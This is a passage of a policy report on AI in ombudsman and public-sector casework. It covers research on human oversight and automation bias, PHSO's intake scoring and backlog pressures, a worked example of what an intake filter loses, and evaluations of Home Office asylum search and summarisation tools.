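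Explanations may also increase trust without improving decisions. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) reports an experiment on predictive policing, in which software forecasts crime. Retired police officers and lay people received explanations as text, as pictures or as both. The combined version increased the officers' trust in the system but did not improve their decisions. None of the three formats helped people trust the system only when it deserved trust.

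Worledge and colleagues cite several studies in which explanations made people more likely to follow wrong advice. A language model can write a convincing explanation for a wrong answer, and the explanation may not reflect how the model reached that answer. If Joan's caseworker read in the software's output that "the trust's response was timely because a doctor attended shortly after midnight", the explanation would make the mistake more persuasive.

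A source link works differently because it lets the caseworker check the advice against its source. Worledge and colleagues built links into their assistant because research they cite found that people relied less on wrong advice when they could verify it against evidence. However, they compared students who had the whole assistant with students who had nothing, so they could not measure how much the links contributed.

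Links cannot show what an assistant has left out. The Los Angeles assistant partly avoided this problem because it had to answer every item on a fixed list. If it found no proof of the debtor's address, it reported that requirement as not satisfied, so the student knew what to look for. There is no complete list of this kind for a hospital complaint.

Making people decide before they see the advice seems to help more than explaining the advice to them. Ben Green, who co-authored the risk-score experiments, cites *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) for this finding and for the finding that explanations did not help. The evidence comes from online workers who made quick predictions from short descriptions. Students in Los Angeles were not made to decide first, since the AI recommendation appeared above the boxes where they entered their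 own answers.

For Joan's caseworker, deciding first would mean reading the records and writing down whether the doctor came too late before opening the software's recommendation. If her view and the recommendation differed, she would have a reason to go back to the chart. But deciding first would also use up much of the time the software was supposed to save. And if she based her first view on an AI chronology that left out the 23:40 readings, she would have committed herself to a conclusion without them, and an AI recommendation drawn from the same chronology would appear to confirm it.

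### The case against relying on human oversight

Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people generally can't do the checking these policies rely on. The experiments he reviews suggest that people struggle to tell good advice from bad, and that the usual remedies, such as explanations, do not solve this.

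If he is right, a human reviewer gives weak protection against a bad tool. Green also argues that requiring a reviewer can make things worse, because it legitimises systems that public bodies would otherwise have to justify or abandon. For example, a public body might hesitate to buy software that wrongly rejects one complaint in ten. The purchase looks much safer if a person has to approve each rejection, even though that person may catch few of the errors.

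The rule also shifts blame to the caseworker. Suppose PHSO gave its caseworkers a recommendation tool and expected them to finish each case more quickly. One of them accepts the tool's "do not uphold" recommendation on Joan's complaint, and a reviewer later finds the 23:40 readings. It would be easy to blame the caseworker for failing to check and to overlook the managers who cut the time for checking and the company that sold the tool, because they are further from the mistake. Green concludes that an agency should have to show that oversight works before relying on it.

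This argument applies to ombudsmen's published rules even if their writers are sincere. The statement "AI will not make our decisions" reassures complainants about who decides, but it can also reassure the ombudsman's own board, which may then approve a tool without asking for evidence that caseworkers catch its mistakes.

Green's conclusion depends heavily on how poorly people check. He accepts that asking them for a preliminary decision can help. Much of the evidence also concerns risk scores, which reviewers often cannot verify because nobody yet knows whether the defendant will return to court. A caseworker with enough time can usually check when a doctor's visit took place by looking in the records, so this part of her job is easier than a judge's. Finding omitted evidence is harder, and Green's argument is strongest there.

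### Replies to Green

People also make mistakes without AI. Before testing their assistant, Worledge and colleagues audited 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles court had already given judgment. The court should have refused judgment in 4% of them, reduced the amount in 10%, and required the company to correct its papers first in 32%. The court had refused none of the 92 requests that the researchers sampled before knowing the result, although six had defects serious enough to prevent judgment.

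These figures weaken any argument that compares an AI-assisted reviewer with a careful human who has unlimited time. Court staff in Los Angeles have four minutes per case, while the research assistants who did the audit took about 14. A tired reviewer with a decent tool may well do better than a tired reviewer alone. But this is a better argument for the tool than for the human oversight. Green's complaint is that the human adds less protection than the rule is supposed to provide, and a high error rate among unaided staff is consistent with that.

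Several studies have found little automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares 1,592 members of the US public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy, all of whom received advice from an AI decision-support system. The public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. If caseworkers behaved the same way, an ombudsman would have more reason to worry about staff relying on the AI too little than too much.

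That experiment tested only whether people follow wrong information that appears on the screen, and not whether they notice omissions.

*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, concludes that AI aids have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions so far. This suggests that judges are not simply deferring to the aids, but also that the aids have not improved decisions much. The review also finds large gaps in research on how judges respond to AI advice and how their responses vary between judges and courts.

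A small average effect can hide a large effect on some cases. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines verbatim transcripts of child welfare caseworkers discussing real families. The caseworkers ignored scores in the middle of the range but paid attention to extreme ones. If PHSO staff treated severity scores the same way, the software would have little effect on most complaints but could greatly affect those it rated lowest. Joan's complaint might be among them if she had described her husband's death too briefly.

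The study is unusually relevant because these caseworkers were doing their own jobs. It does not show whether they were right to treat scores this way. Extreme scores may be more informative than middling ones, so ignoring middling scores could be a sensible habit rather than a bias.

Results for one kind of system may not apply to another. Rystrøm and colleagues classified public-sector AI by type and reviewed highly cited research on it. They found that 31% of the papers used one kind of AI to explain why the research mattered but studied a different kind, and that 41% drew broader conclusions than the system they studied could support. A risk score gives a caseworker one number to accept or reject, while a summary written by a language model can influence her through the order of events, the choice of verbs and the facts it omits. Findings about scores, whether worrying or reassuring,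 therefore can't be assumed to apply to AI summaries.

### What people on the receiving end consider fair

Complainants may want a human decision even if it is no more accurate. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Minhao Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia report two experiments in which members of the public assessed the fairness of legal proceedings led by a human or an AI judge. Participants considered the human-led proceedings fairer, but the gap narrowed if the AI judge held a hearing or gave a decision that people could understand.

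People seemed to prefer a human mainly because they believed a person would decide more accurately and consider the case more thoroughly. If so, a human who only signs off on an AI's decision would not give them what they want. Joan might feel fairly treated when she saw a caseworker's name on the final report, but feel differently if she learned that the caseworker had spent ten minutes on an AI draft. This is an inference, because the experiments compared human judges with AI judges and did not test how people react to a human who approves an AI decision.

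Perceived fairness is also a poor guide to whether a procedure is sound. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on online police services that recommend what a citizen should do. The second, with 1,005 participants, tested explanations that included specific instructions for getting the result the person wanted. The paper concludes that any kind of explanation increased trust, and suggests that people may be responding to the government's effort to explain, regardless of what the explanation contains.

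An ombudsman could therefore raise satisfaction by adding fluent AI-written reasons to its decisions, even if the reasons were wrong. Joan, who has never seen the observation chart, would struggle to tell whether they were correct.

### From one afternoon to a year of cases

Most of these experiments used vignettes, short invented or simplified cases that participants read in one sitting. A vignette can isolate the effect of one change, such as the teacher's ethnic background, because everything else stays the same, but it cannot reproduce the actual job. The Dutch police officers saw a few sentences and a map, with all the facts in view, whereas Derek's file runs to 400 pages. The officers also had no queue of unfinished cases and no manager counting how many they closed. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, reports Green's point that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases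 to review.

Participants in an experiment may see several errors in an hour, because researchers need enough wrong advice to measure how people respond. In an office, a good tool might be wrong so rarely that staff stop expecting errors. Suppose a caseworker decides 200 complaints a year with a tool that makes a serious mistake in 2% of them. Checking each file for half an hour would take her 100 hours a year and catch at most four mistakes. Since almost every check would confirm that the tool was right, she might reasonably start to check less, and nobody would notice until someone challenged the decision in one of the four cases.

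Selten and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call for research on repeated use. They observe that automation bias occurs mainly in fields where people have long used highly reliable systems. The officers in their own study, who showed little automation bias, used an unfamiliar system at most three times.

Experience could also make people better at checking. A caseworker might learn that a tool misreads handwritten times and check the chart whenever a case depends on a night shift. Court staff in Los Angeles often have months of practice and receive feedback from judges, while the law students had neither. But the students had an explicit checklist and more than twice the court's usual time, both of which probably improved the results of those who worked without AI.

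Researchers can study decisions in conditions closer to real work by giving officials advice on some cases and withholding it on others. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) sets out statistical methods for such experiments and applies them to the Public Safety Assessment, a US pretrial risk score. An ombudsman could run a similar trial of a summary tool to see whether it changes the proportion of complaints upheld.

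A change in that proportion would show that the tool affected decisions, but not whether it made them better or worse. The Los Angeles researchers could measure accuracy only because they had at least three people check every case against detailed legal guidelines. Even so, two people checking the same case disagreed about 12% of the time on whether the date of last payment was proved and in time. It is harder to judge whether a hospital's care fell far below the proper standard, and two experienced caseworkers who had read all of Derek's records might disagree.

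## Sorting complaints at intake: when prioritising becomes deciding

The people in those experiments always had a case to assess, but a complaint that fails intake triage may never reach anyone who weighs the evidence. If that happened to Joan Pickering's complaint, it would not help her that PHSO's caseworkers were good at catching a tool's mistakes. The way PHSO now chooses cases shows how much depends on intake, even without AI.

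### PHSO's score out of ten

PHSO gives complaints a score out of 10 under its Public Value Model. Its chief executive, Rebecca Hilsenrath, described the scoring to the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee on 24 March 2026. PHSO spent 18 months developing the model, tried it on about 4,500 cases and launched it in April 2025. The score covers four aspects of a case:

- the severity of the injustice to the complainant
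- "access to justice", which includes whether a characteristic such as disability had something to do with what went wrong
- wider public interest, such as a debate in Parliament or coverage in the media
- signs of a systemic problem

Hilsenrath did not describe AI as doing any of this scoring. Under this model, though, a triage score can end a case, because PHSO does not investigate complaints that score too low. The effect on the complainant would be the same if software had produced the score. PHSO's 2026 AI policy does not rule this out, since it reserves decisions for people only after triage.

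At launch, PHSO investigated complaints that scored above a threshold of two. In November 2025 it raised the threshold to three because of rising demand. In February 2026 it considered raising it to four, but decided not to because it did not want to turn away the complaints that would no longer have qualified.

In one of Hilsenrath's examples, a patient in moderate pain who had to wait too long for surgery would score three, so PHSO would have investigated the complaint in the summer of 2025 but not at the end of the year. In another, a case that scored four, a man complained that a hospital had discharged his mother with a kidney tumour and that nobody had monitored her properly. She developed cancer and died. If PHSO had raised the threshold in February, it would have stopped investigating complaints like his.

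She also pointed out that only an investigation could establish whether such a death was avoidable. A score at intake can't establish this, whether a person or a program produces it. The score reflects how serious the allegation is, and PHSO gathers most of the evidence only if the score is high enough.

Charlotte Cane MP asked whether PHSO might investigate a complaint now but reject the same one six months later. Hilsenrath agreed it might, and said PHSO would start warning complainants about this in its letters. PHSO uses the threshold to match the number of investigations to the number of staff. Paula Sussex, the ombudsman, expects to use the model in the same way if Parliament lets people complain about government departments without going through an MP, which would probably bring in more complaints.

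Two people who suffered the same harm can get different scores, because a complaint about a hospital that has recently been in the news may score higher than one about a hospital that has not. That makes sense for an ombudsman who wants to prevent further harm, but complainants can't control whether their hospital has been in the news. PHSO is also considering giving lower priority to complaints about NHS trusts that followed its standards for handling complaints. But the trust in Joan's case could have followed those standards, replying on time and in the right format, and still been wrong about when the doctor came.

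PHSO decided to revise its severity scale instead of raising the threshold in February. It also decided to count a complainant's disability or race only if it was linked to the complaint, and asked the Treasury for money to hire more caseworkers. Hilsenrath said PHSO would have to reconsider the threshold if the Treasury refused.

### More complaints than staff can investigate

PHSO had raised its productivity by about 20% in three years, but demand grew faster. In March it had about 3,400 cases waiting for a caseworker, and it forecast that this queue would reach about 5,500 a year later if the trend continued. It expected to need about 16,000 investigations a year, roughly twice as many as three years earlier. It aimed to have a queue of about 1,000 and a wait of one or two months by March 2027. By November 2026, the Public Service Ombudsman's *Making a complaint* page listed waits of up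 to eight months and a 31% rise over the past year in complaints needing further investigation.

In March 2026 the Financial Ombudsman Service budgeted for 199,000 new complaints in 2026–27 and thought volumes were stabilising, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FOS 2026/27 Plans and Budget* (2026). It now expects 228,600 this year and is budgeting for 273,100 in 2027–28, LBC reports. An ombudsman that sets an intake threshold to fit its forecast may have to change the threshold within months.

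The Legal Ombudsman handles complaints about lawyers in England and Wales. It received 14,259 new complaints in 2025–26, 37% more than the year before, according to its annual data. (Its press release gives 14,529, but the lower figure fits the stated increase of 3,812.) The number it accepted rose by only 16%, to 8,412, according to its *Rising demand highlights opportunities to improve legal services*. A growing share of its work is therefore sorting complaints it does not go on to resolve.

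Other offices report similar growth. In Wales, the ombudsman receives three times as many complaints as it did 20 years ago, according to Betteley's *Public services complaints in Wales reach record high* (2026). In Ontario, Canada, the ombudsman handled a record 35,023 cases in 2025–26 after a 43% rise in three years, according to Ombudsman Ontario's *35,000+ Ontarians sought help with more services than ever from Ontario's Ombudsman* (2026).

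### Complaints written with AI

AI accounts for some of this demand, though nobody has established how much. The Legal Ombudsman commissioned a survey of 2,196 adults and reviewed 200 of its own files for *AI and complaints: removing barriers, reinforcing divides?* (main results in Rose 2026, *LeO*). About a fifth of those surveyed had made or considered a formal complaint about a regulated service in the past year, and 54% of that group had used AI to help. In 51% of the files, the reviewers found signs of AI such as heavy use of bold text, legal references that nobody could substantiate, and no clear request for a remedy. People can produce all of these without AI, so the 51% is an estimate.

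Estimates from elsewhere vary. Which?'s *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'* reports that up to a third of a sample of recent complaints to the Financial Ombudsman Service appeared to be AI-generated or heavily AI-assisted. New Law Journal's *JUSTICE research finds AI chatbot chaos* (2026) reports research by the charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab, which found that one in six people with a recent legal dispute had used a chatbot to discuss it or to draft complaints. That figure includes people who never complained to an ombudsman, so it could be much lower than the Legal Ombudsman's without contradicting it.

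Extra length is a particular problem at intake, where staff are supposed to read quickly. The chief executive of Lawyers in Local Government told the *Guardian* that a typical complaint to an English council has grown from about two pages to about 20 (reported in Media Drum World's *AI clog*, 2026). The Financial Ombudsman Service has received replies of more than 200 pages to a six-page provisional decision. AI can also make a complaint clearer. In the Legal Ombudsman's survey, 75% of the people who had used AI agreed that it helped them to understand the process and feel more confident.

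Among survey respondents who used AI to help them decide whether to complain, it influenced 47% towards not complaining and 32% towards complaining. Chatbots are therefore already doing a kind of intake triage that no ombudsman controls. The Legal Ombudsman does not know what advice the chatbots gave, or whether the complaints people dropped were good ones.

Among people who had made or considered a complaint, 70% of those under 35 used AI, compared with 16% of those over 55. A triage tool that favoured complaints setting out the harm and the public interest in well-ordered paragraphs could therefore favour younger people, even if it did not use age as an input.

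PHSO at first published little about how its scoring worked, partly because it knew that complainants used AI and it wanted fair results. It later decided to explain the model on its website and suggest prompts for people who use chatbots. People who understand the criteria can leave out irrelevant material and challenge a bad score, but a chatbot can also use the criteria to make a complaint sound more serious than it is. PHSO asks people to describe their experience in their own words, but it cannot enforce this.

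### Readiness checks and dismissals

The Financial Ombudsman Service plans to introduce a registration stage in 2027 to check that a complaint is within its powers and ready to investigate before a caseworker receives it. Its *Modernising the Redress System* (2026) gives three reasons: cases that arrive without key information take over three weeks longer to reach a first assessment; in about 500 cases a year, staff ask for more information at least ten times; and more than 20% of cases go back from investigation to an earlier stage.

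The service promises to keep readiness separate from whether the complaint is justified. Consumer groups and firms both asked for this distinction, but it is hard to maintain. Suppose a woman says that her former partner took out a loan in her name. If a readiness check requires the loan agreement and she has never seen it, she fails the check because of the fraud she is complaining about. A caseworker could ask the lender for the agreement, but a program that only checked for attachments would mark her complaint incomplete.

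Asking for more information at the start may also put people off. In a YouGov survey for the service, about a quarter of respondents said that earlier requests for information could make them less likely to pursue a complaint. They were predicting their own behaviour, and some would carry on anyway. The service is testing the approach on fraud and scam cases from October 2026 and will check whether customers stay engaged. It expects that complaints unlikely to proceed will leave the process sooner, which will be useful only if staff can tell a hopeless complaint from one made by someone who needs help.

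Rules in force since 1 October 2026 also let the service dismiss complaints that another body could handle better, or that come from people who behave abusively or unreasonably. The service treats dismissal for bad behaviour as a last resort. In 2024–25, before these rules applied, it dismissed just over 1,000 of the more than 225,000 complaints it resolved. It will report on the new rules after a year.

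Software would be a poor judge of unreasonable behaviour. The service gave 134 people a final warning about their behaviour in 2024–25, and almost half of the warnings involved a complainant it had identified as vulnerable. Long, repetitive, legalistic messages can be a sign of harassment, distress or an ordinary person using a chatbot. The service has promised to consider each person's circumstances before dismissing a complaint, and software cannot do that by counting pages or emails.

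### What a filter loses: an illustrative calculation

In this invented example, an ombudsman receives 10,000 complaints, of which 2,000 have merit, meaning a proper investigation would uphold them. Software passes 95% of the complaints with merit to staff and rejects 80% of the others.

| | Passed to staff | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With merit | 1,900 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Without merit | 1,600 | 6,400 | 8,000 |
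| Total | 3,500 | 6,500 | 10,000 |

Staff read and decide 3,500 complaints, but nobody reads the other 6,500, which include 100 sound ones. The ombudsman could still say truthfully that humans decide all the cases it investigates.

The software would look good by most of the usual measures. Its supplier could advertise that 98.5% of its rejections were correct. If staff made no mistakes, the proportion of complaints upheld would rise from 20% of those received to 54% of those investigated, and managers might take this as proof that the filter was finding the right cases.

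Real figures can be misread in the same way. PHSO upholds or partly upholds about 60% of complaints, which Sussex offered as evidence that it is not biased towards the organisations it investigates. LGSCO received 3,938 complaints and enquiries about adult social care in 2025–26 and upheld 77% of the 904 cases it investigated that year, according to its *Complaints about adult social care rise 22% annually*. These rates suggest that the investigations were worth doing, but they contain no information about the complaints that staff did not investigate.

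The ombudsman could ask staff to check 200 of the 6,500 rejections at random. If 100 of the 6,500 were sound, staff would find about three on average, and the chance of finding none would be about 4.5%, or (6,400/6,500)²⁰⁰. If they found three, they could conclude only that the total was probably between 20 and 280. These figures also hold only if reviewers can recognise a sound complaint by reading it, but Joan's would look sound only to someone who had seen the observation chart or thought of asking for it.

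Requests for review are an even less reliable way to find the 100. PHSO upheld 8% of the requests for review it received in the year before the hearing, which was 1% or less of all its cases. That could mean nearly all its decisions are right, or that many people with good grounds for a review never ask for one. A random check, unlike requests for review, includes people who gave up.

A less strict filter would reject fewer sound complaints but give staff more to read. If it passed 97.5% of the sound complaints and rejected only 60% of the rest, it would lose 50 sound complaints instead of 100. Staff would then have to read 5,150 complaints instead of 3,500, or 33 extra for each sound one saved. An ombudsman with an eight-month queue may decide that its staff cannot take on the extra reading. That would be a decision about who gets an investigation, even if it appeared only as a setting in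 the software.

The software could also repeat its mistakes. An ombudsman normally learns whether a complaint had merit by investigating it, so it has no results for the 6,500. If the supplier retrained the software on past cases, the 100 sound complaints would either be missing from the data or be recorded as correct rejections. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. PHSO would face this problem if it trained a model on its Public Value Model scores, because it does not investigate complaints that fall below the threshold.

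### Ordering, routing, recommending and closing

Software can act on a complaint at intake in four ways, which differ in how a mistake affects Joan and who might notice it.

| Use of software | What happens to Joan's complaint | Possible harm from a mistake | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering the queue | It goes near the back | A long wait, or no investigation at all | Staff who compare it with other waiting cases |
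| Routing | It goes to a team that deals with slow replies | Lost time | The caseworker who opens it |
| Recommending closure | A caseworker sees "not ready for us" and approves | A wrong refusal with a human signature | The caseworker, if she reads the trust's letter |
| Closing | Joan receives an email | A wrong refusal that nobody read | Joan |

Routing is the safest of these, because a caseworker who opens a complaint about a death from sepsis will see that it does not belong with complaints about slow replies. It would be much less safe if one of the teams existed to close weak cases quickly. Staff there would expect a weak case, so sending them a complaint would be close to recommending that it be closed.

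A caseworker who has to approve each closure can in principle correct the software every time. But in the illustrative calculation only one rejection in 65 is wrong, so she may stop expecting mistakes before she gets to Joan's complaint.

Automatic closure is easiest to defend where an error is easy to reverse, as with a form accidentally submitted twice. Refusing a late complaint involves discretion, and at the Legal Ombudsman the consumer can ask an ombudsman to review the refusal, according to Legal Futures' *One in four complaints to Legal Ombudsman outside new time limits*.

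### When a low place in the queue is a refusal

Putting complaints in order is harmless while the queue is steady or shrinking, because staff will eventually reach the last case. In a growing queue, they may never reach the complaints ranked lowest, even though each one keeps its place.

PHSO's forecast in March implied that its queue would grow by about 2,100 cases over the year, with about 16,000 a year needing investigation. Taking cases strictly by date would make everyone wait a little longer, whereas taking them strictly by score would mean that staff didn't reach the lowest-scoring cases, roughly one in eight, for as long as the trend lasted. This simplifies PHSO's process, which also uses a threshold and lets managers move urgent cases up, but it shows how ranking cases can leave some uninvestigated without anyone having decided to refuse them.

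A low place in the queue amounts to refusal when something is likely to end the complaint before its turn comes. A change in criteria can do this at PHSO, because PHSO applies new criteria to cases already waiting. Complainants may also give up or die. The Financial Ombudsman Service resolved about 225,000 cases in 2024–25, and complainants withdrew or abandoned more than 10% of these before receiving a first assessment. Some had probably settled with the firm or changed their minds, so the figure is an upper limit on how many gave up because of delay.

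Evidence also deteriorates while a complaint waits in PHSO's own queue, for the same reasons Hilsenrath gave in defending the 12-month time limit for complaints: staff move on, memories fade and records become harder to obtain. If a caseworker reaches Joan's complaint after eight months, the chart will probably still exist, but the nurse who telephoned for a doctor may have left the hospital and forgotten the call. An investigation could then fail for lack of evidence that was available when Joan complained.

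Hilsenrath described a case in which someone had to queue twice. The complainant waited until their turn came, and PHSO then closed the case because the organisation wanted to do more work on it. When the complainant returned, PHSO put them at the back of the queue. She accepted that this was unhelpful. No AI was involved, but software that sorted cases only by the latest date of receipt would also send everyone in that position to the back of the queue.

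In one respect, openly refusing a complaint treats the person better than leaving it in a queue with little chance of investigation. If PHSO told Joan in the first week that her complaint had scored three and that it would not investigate, she would have a decision, some reasons and a chance to ask for a review. If it left her in the queue for eight months and then applied a higher threshold, she would get the same result later, when the evidence was weaker. A rule that requires a human to decide refusals but not rankings gives an ombudsman a reason to rank complaints low instead of refusing them.

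### The case for automating intake

Long waits also deny people justice. Many of the people waiting behind 6,400 complaints without merit have good cases, and faster sorting would get them an answer while it could still help. Hilsenrath told the committee that PHSO's waiting times were unacceptable. An ombudsman that refused on principle to automate any part of intake would be accepting those waits on behalf of people who had no say in that choice.

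Hiring more staff would reduce waits without filtering complaints, but only slowly. The Department for Work and Pensions has given the Pensions Ombudsman three years of extra funding to recruit and train people to work through its backlog. In a minister's answer of 2 December (UK Parliament, *Pensions Ombudsman*, 2026), the department was still expecting waits to shorten once the new staff were fully operational. At PHSO, caseworkers train for ten months before they handle cases alone, so hiring now could help with next year's queue but would do little for people already waiting.

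Human sorting is also uneven. The Financial Ombudsman Service wants a registration stage partly because some cases now reach investigation much readier than others. PHSO decided to review its severity scale to make it easier to use and check that it was fair, which suggests staff had found it hard to apply. These examples don't show how often two caseworkers would treat the same complaint differently, but caseworkers who are short of time and reading about distressing events are unlikely to agree every time.

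A fixed formula gives the same answer whenever it receives the same information, and an ombudsman can rerun it on old complaints to see who would be worse off if the formula changed. A language model is less dependable, and a severity score based on summaries like those in Rickman's test could differ between men and women. An ombudsman can still run that kind of test on software, but it is much harder to run on a caseworker, who may remember the first version of a complaint when she reads the second.

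The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, is exploring commercial AI tools such as Harvey and Legora to deal with a surge in complaints, according to Law360's *SRA Eyes Legal AI Tools To Tackle Surge In Complaints*. In *AI-Generated Complaints* (2026), the law firm Shakespeare Martineau warns universities against answering AI-generated complaints with AI-generated decisions, arguing that long automated replies are unlikely to resolve long automated submissions.

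The case for automation is strongest if people currently make more mistakes than the software would. Suppose that overworked intake staff at the invented ombudsman passed only 90% of the sound complaints. They would turn away 200 people with good cases, and a filter that turned away 100 would be an improvement, even though nobody read the complaints it rejected. An ombudsman can make this comparison only if it knows how many sound complaints its staff turn away now. To find out, it would have to investigate a random sample of the complaints it had refused, even though it already has too few caseworkers for those it has accepted.

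## AI that prepares files and drafts decisions: what live use shows

Once a complaint or claim is past intake, public bodies now use AI to help gather the evidence, read it and write the decision. How much of the decision the caseworker still makes depends on whether she reads the source documents, who writes the first draft of the reasons, and whether anyone records when she disagrees with the software.

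### Sorting and bundling at the Legal Ombudsman

The Legal Ombudsman has tried AI at several points between a complaint's arrival and the final decision. *An update on LeO's digital transformation strategy* (2026), a paper for its January 2026 board meeting, describes how the ombudsman rebuilt its online complaint form and then introduced automated triage, which uses some of the information people enter. The ombudsman credits this with clearing backlogs quickly and reducing manual work. But the paper contains no figures and does not explain whether the software only sends complaints to the right team or can also turn them away.

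The ombudsman also planned a custom-built tool for bundling evidence, which means assembling a case's documents into one ordered file. It cancelled the project because its 2025–26 budget came through too late to finish the tool within the financial year. It then produced a small proof of concept that handles one time-consuming bundling task, and it plans to add more pieces using its own staff during 2026–27.

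It may be better to start with a tool that does one task, because staff can check its work, for example by counting pages to confirm that every page that went in also came out. Checking becomes harder as more tools are added and start using each other's output, which is why the European Commission's draft guidelines assess connected tools together.

### Searching country policy for asylum claims

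The most detailed public evidence comes from asylum casework. Home Office caseworkers need to know about conditions in a claimant's country, which the department describes in its published country policy and information notes. Its Asylum Policy Search tool uses a language model to answer caseworkers' typed questions from those notes and from replies to earlier research requests. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), caseworkers cannot rely on the answer alone and need to open the full document.

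The Home Office tested the tool between October and December 2024. Fifty caseworkers used it and 30 did not, and together they logged 484 cases. Those with the tool spent 37 minutes less per case on country research, about 12 minutes less before the interview and 25 less while writing the decision. The two groups had a similar mix of nationalities and types of claim, so easier cases probably do not explain the difference.

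Users reported that the tool gave them enough information and references for 82% of their queries. In a survey of 39 users, 79% were confident that its answers matched the policy notes and 5% were not. The survey measured confidence, which is a weak substitute for checking a sample of answers against the notes.

The Home Office gave the tool to all asylum caseworkers in July 2025. At first, Home Office experts kept testing it with the country policy team, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*. That testing had stopped by August 2026, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*.

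A case from July 2026 shows why someone has to open the original note. A woman from Morocco, whose family had forced her to marry as a child, lost her asylum claim because of a country policy note that supposedly showed she would be safe there. An appeal judge could find no such note, and the Home Office's own country policy team could not confirm that it had ever existed. Anyone who had tried to open it would have discovered the problem. The judge also saw signs of AI in the earlier decision. *СМИ* (2026), published by the Russian state news agency РИА Новости, relays this account from the *Guardian*. It does not make clear whether the Home Office or the first tribunal wrote the passage citing the note, and it does not connect the invented note to the search tool.

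### Summarising asylum interviews

The Home Office's other tool, Asylum Case Summarisation, comes closer to the decision because it condenses what the claimant said at interview. The transcript can run to 50 pages or more. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, the Open Rights Group's legal opinion, points out that the caseworker who decides the claim may not have met the claimant. For a caseworker who has not, the transcript may be the fullest version of the claimant's story. The claimant can obtain the transcript and the audio recording but not the summary.

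The Home Office piloted the tool in two eight-week periods in 2024. Sixty caseworkers used it in the first period and 45 in the second, while 15 others worked without it for comparison each time. They logged 334 cases with summaries and 95 without. Caseworkers with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average, which implies a drop from about 72 minutes to 49.

Quality reviewers then checked a sample of decisions from each group, and a similar proportion passed in both. The Home Office concluded that the tool had neither improved nor harmed the quality of decisions.

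Users' opinions were mixed. Only 26 of the 60 caseworkers in the first period answered the survey. The published percentages imply that 20 of them thought the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 11 thought it gave the right amount of information, and six were not fully confident in it. According to Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2025), the news site Context reported more dissatisfaction, with half of the caseworkers who tested the tool saying it had given them incorrect information.

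The summaries did not show where in the transcript each point came from, because the designers had left out references to keep the pilot technically simple. A caseworker who doubted a sentence had to search the transcript for its source, and some of those interviewed said this cancelled out much of the time saved.

### What the pilot did not measure

Technical specialists checked every summary before a caseworker saw it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore could not show whether caseworkers would notice a bad summary, and the finding that the tool did not harm decisions applies only to the 91% that passed.

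Even for those, the comparison could have missed a real effect. If 90% of decisions normally pass a quality review, and reviewers had examined all 429 cases, a difference of up to about seven percentage points could still have been due to chance, because the comparison group had only 95 cases. The reviewers examined only a sample, and the Home Office did not publish its size, so they could have missed an even larger difference.

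The Home Office looked for over-reliance mainly by asking caseworkers. None of the 11 it interviewed felt that the summary had influenced their decisions. But people are not reliable judges of such influence. In Green and Chen's experiment with risk scores, participants did not seem to notice that the scores had changed how they weighed a case.

The pilot also did not show whether caseworkers saved the 23 minutes by reading transcripts faster or by reading less of them. The Home Office relied on caseworkers' own logs of their time and published nothing on how much of each transcript they opened. In *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026), the academic and blogger Sam Illingworth argues that the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the record. That goes slightly too far, because a long transcript is quicker to read for someone who already knows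 the outline, and some caseworkers used the summary as a refresher.

The Home Office acknowledged several of these limits. It had chosen the offices because they were available, and it could not yet say whether the tools were worth their cost. It recommended fixes for the known problems before a full rollout and a full evaluation afterwards.

### Checks on live summaries since April 2026

*The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reports that all asylum caseworkers received the summary tool in April 2026. It is based on a six-month investigation by the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation that wants both tools suspended. Much of the report's evidence comes from ministers' replies to two MPs, Bell Ribeiro-Addy and Carla Denyer.

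Between April and July, Home Office experts checked 203 live summaries and failed 45, or 22%. They reviewed 56 summaries a second time and failed 30, or 15% of the original 203. Both rates, reported by the Electronic Immigration Network, are higher than the pilot's 9%. If the second review was more careful, 15% is the better estimate. Assuming the experts chose the summaries at random, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 20%, because the sample is small.

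Unlike in the pilot, nobody vets live summaries before they reach caseworkers, so a caseworker may now be working from one that specialists would have removed in 2024.

The comparison with 9% is also uncertain because the standards seem to have changed. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries that were inaccurate or had information missing. According to a Home Office reply quoted by Illingworth, a live summary fails if the experts consider it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or score it 2 or below for factual consistency. The experts also score relevance, which includes whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score alone cannot fail a summary. An expert could still decide that a summary with a serious omission was not useful, but a fluent, accurate summary that left out one decisive incident could pass.

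Caseworkers report very few problems. Illingworth found that the Home Office's feedback inbox had received seven reports about summaries in four months. The Open Rights Group estimates that the department processed about 70,000 cases in that period. The number of summaries is unknown and could be much lower, but even 7,000 summaries with a 15% failure rate would include about 1,000 bad ones. Caseworkers may be correcting errors without reporting them, or they may not be noticing them. The inbox does not show which, because it contains only the disagreements that someone emailed.

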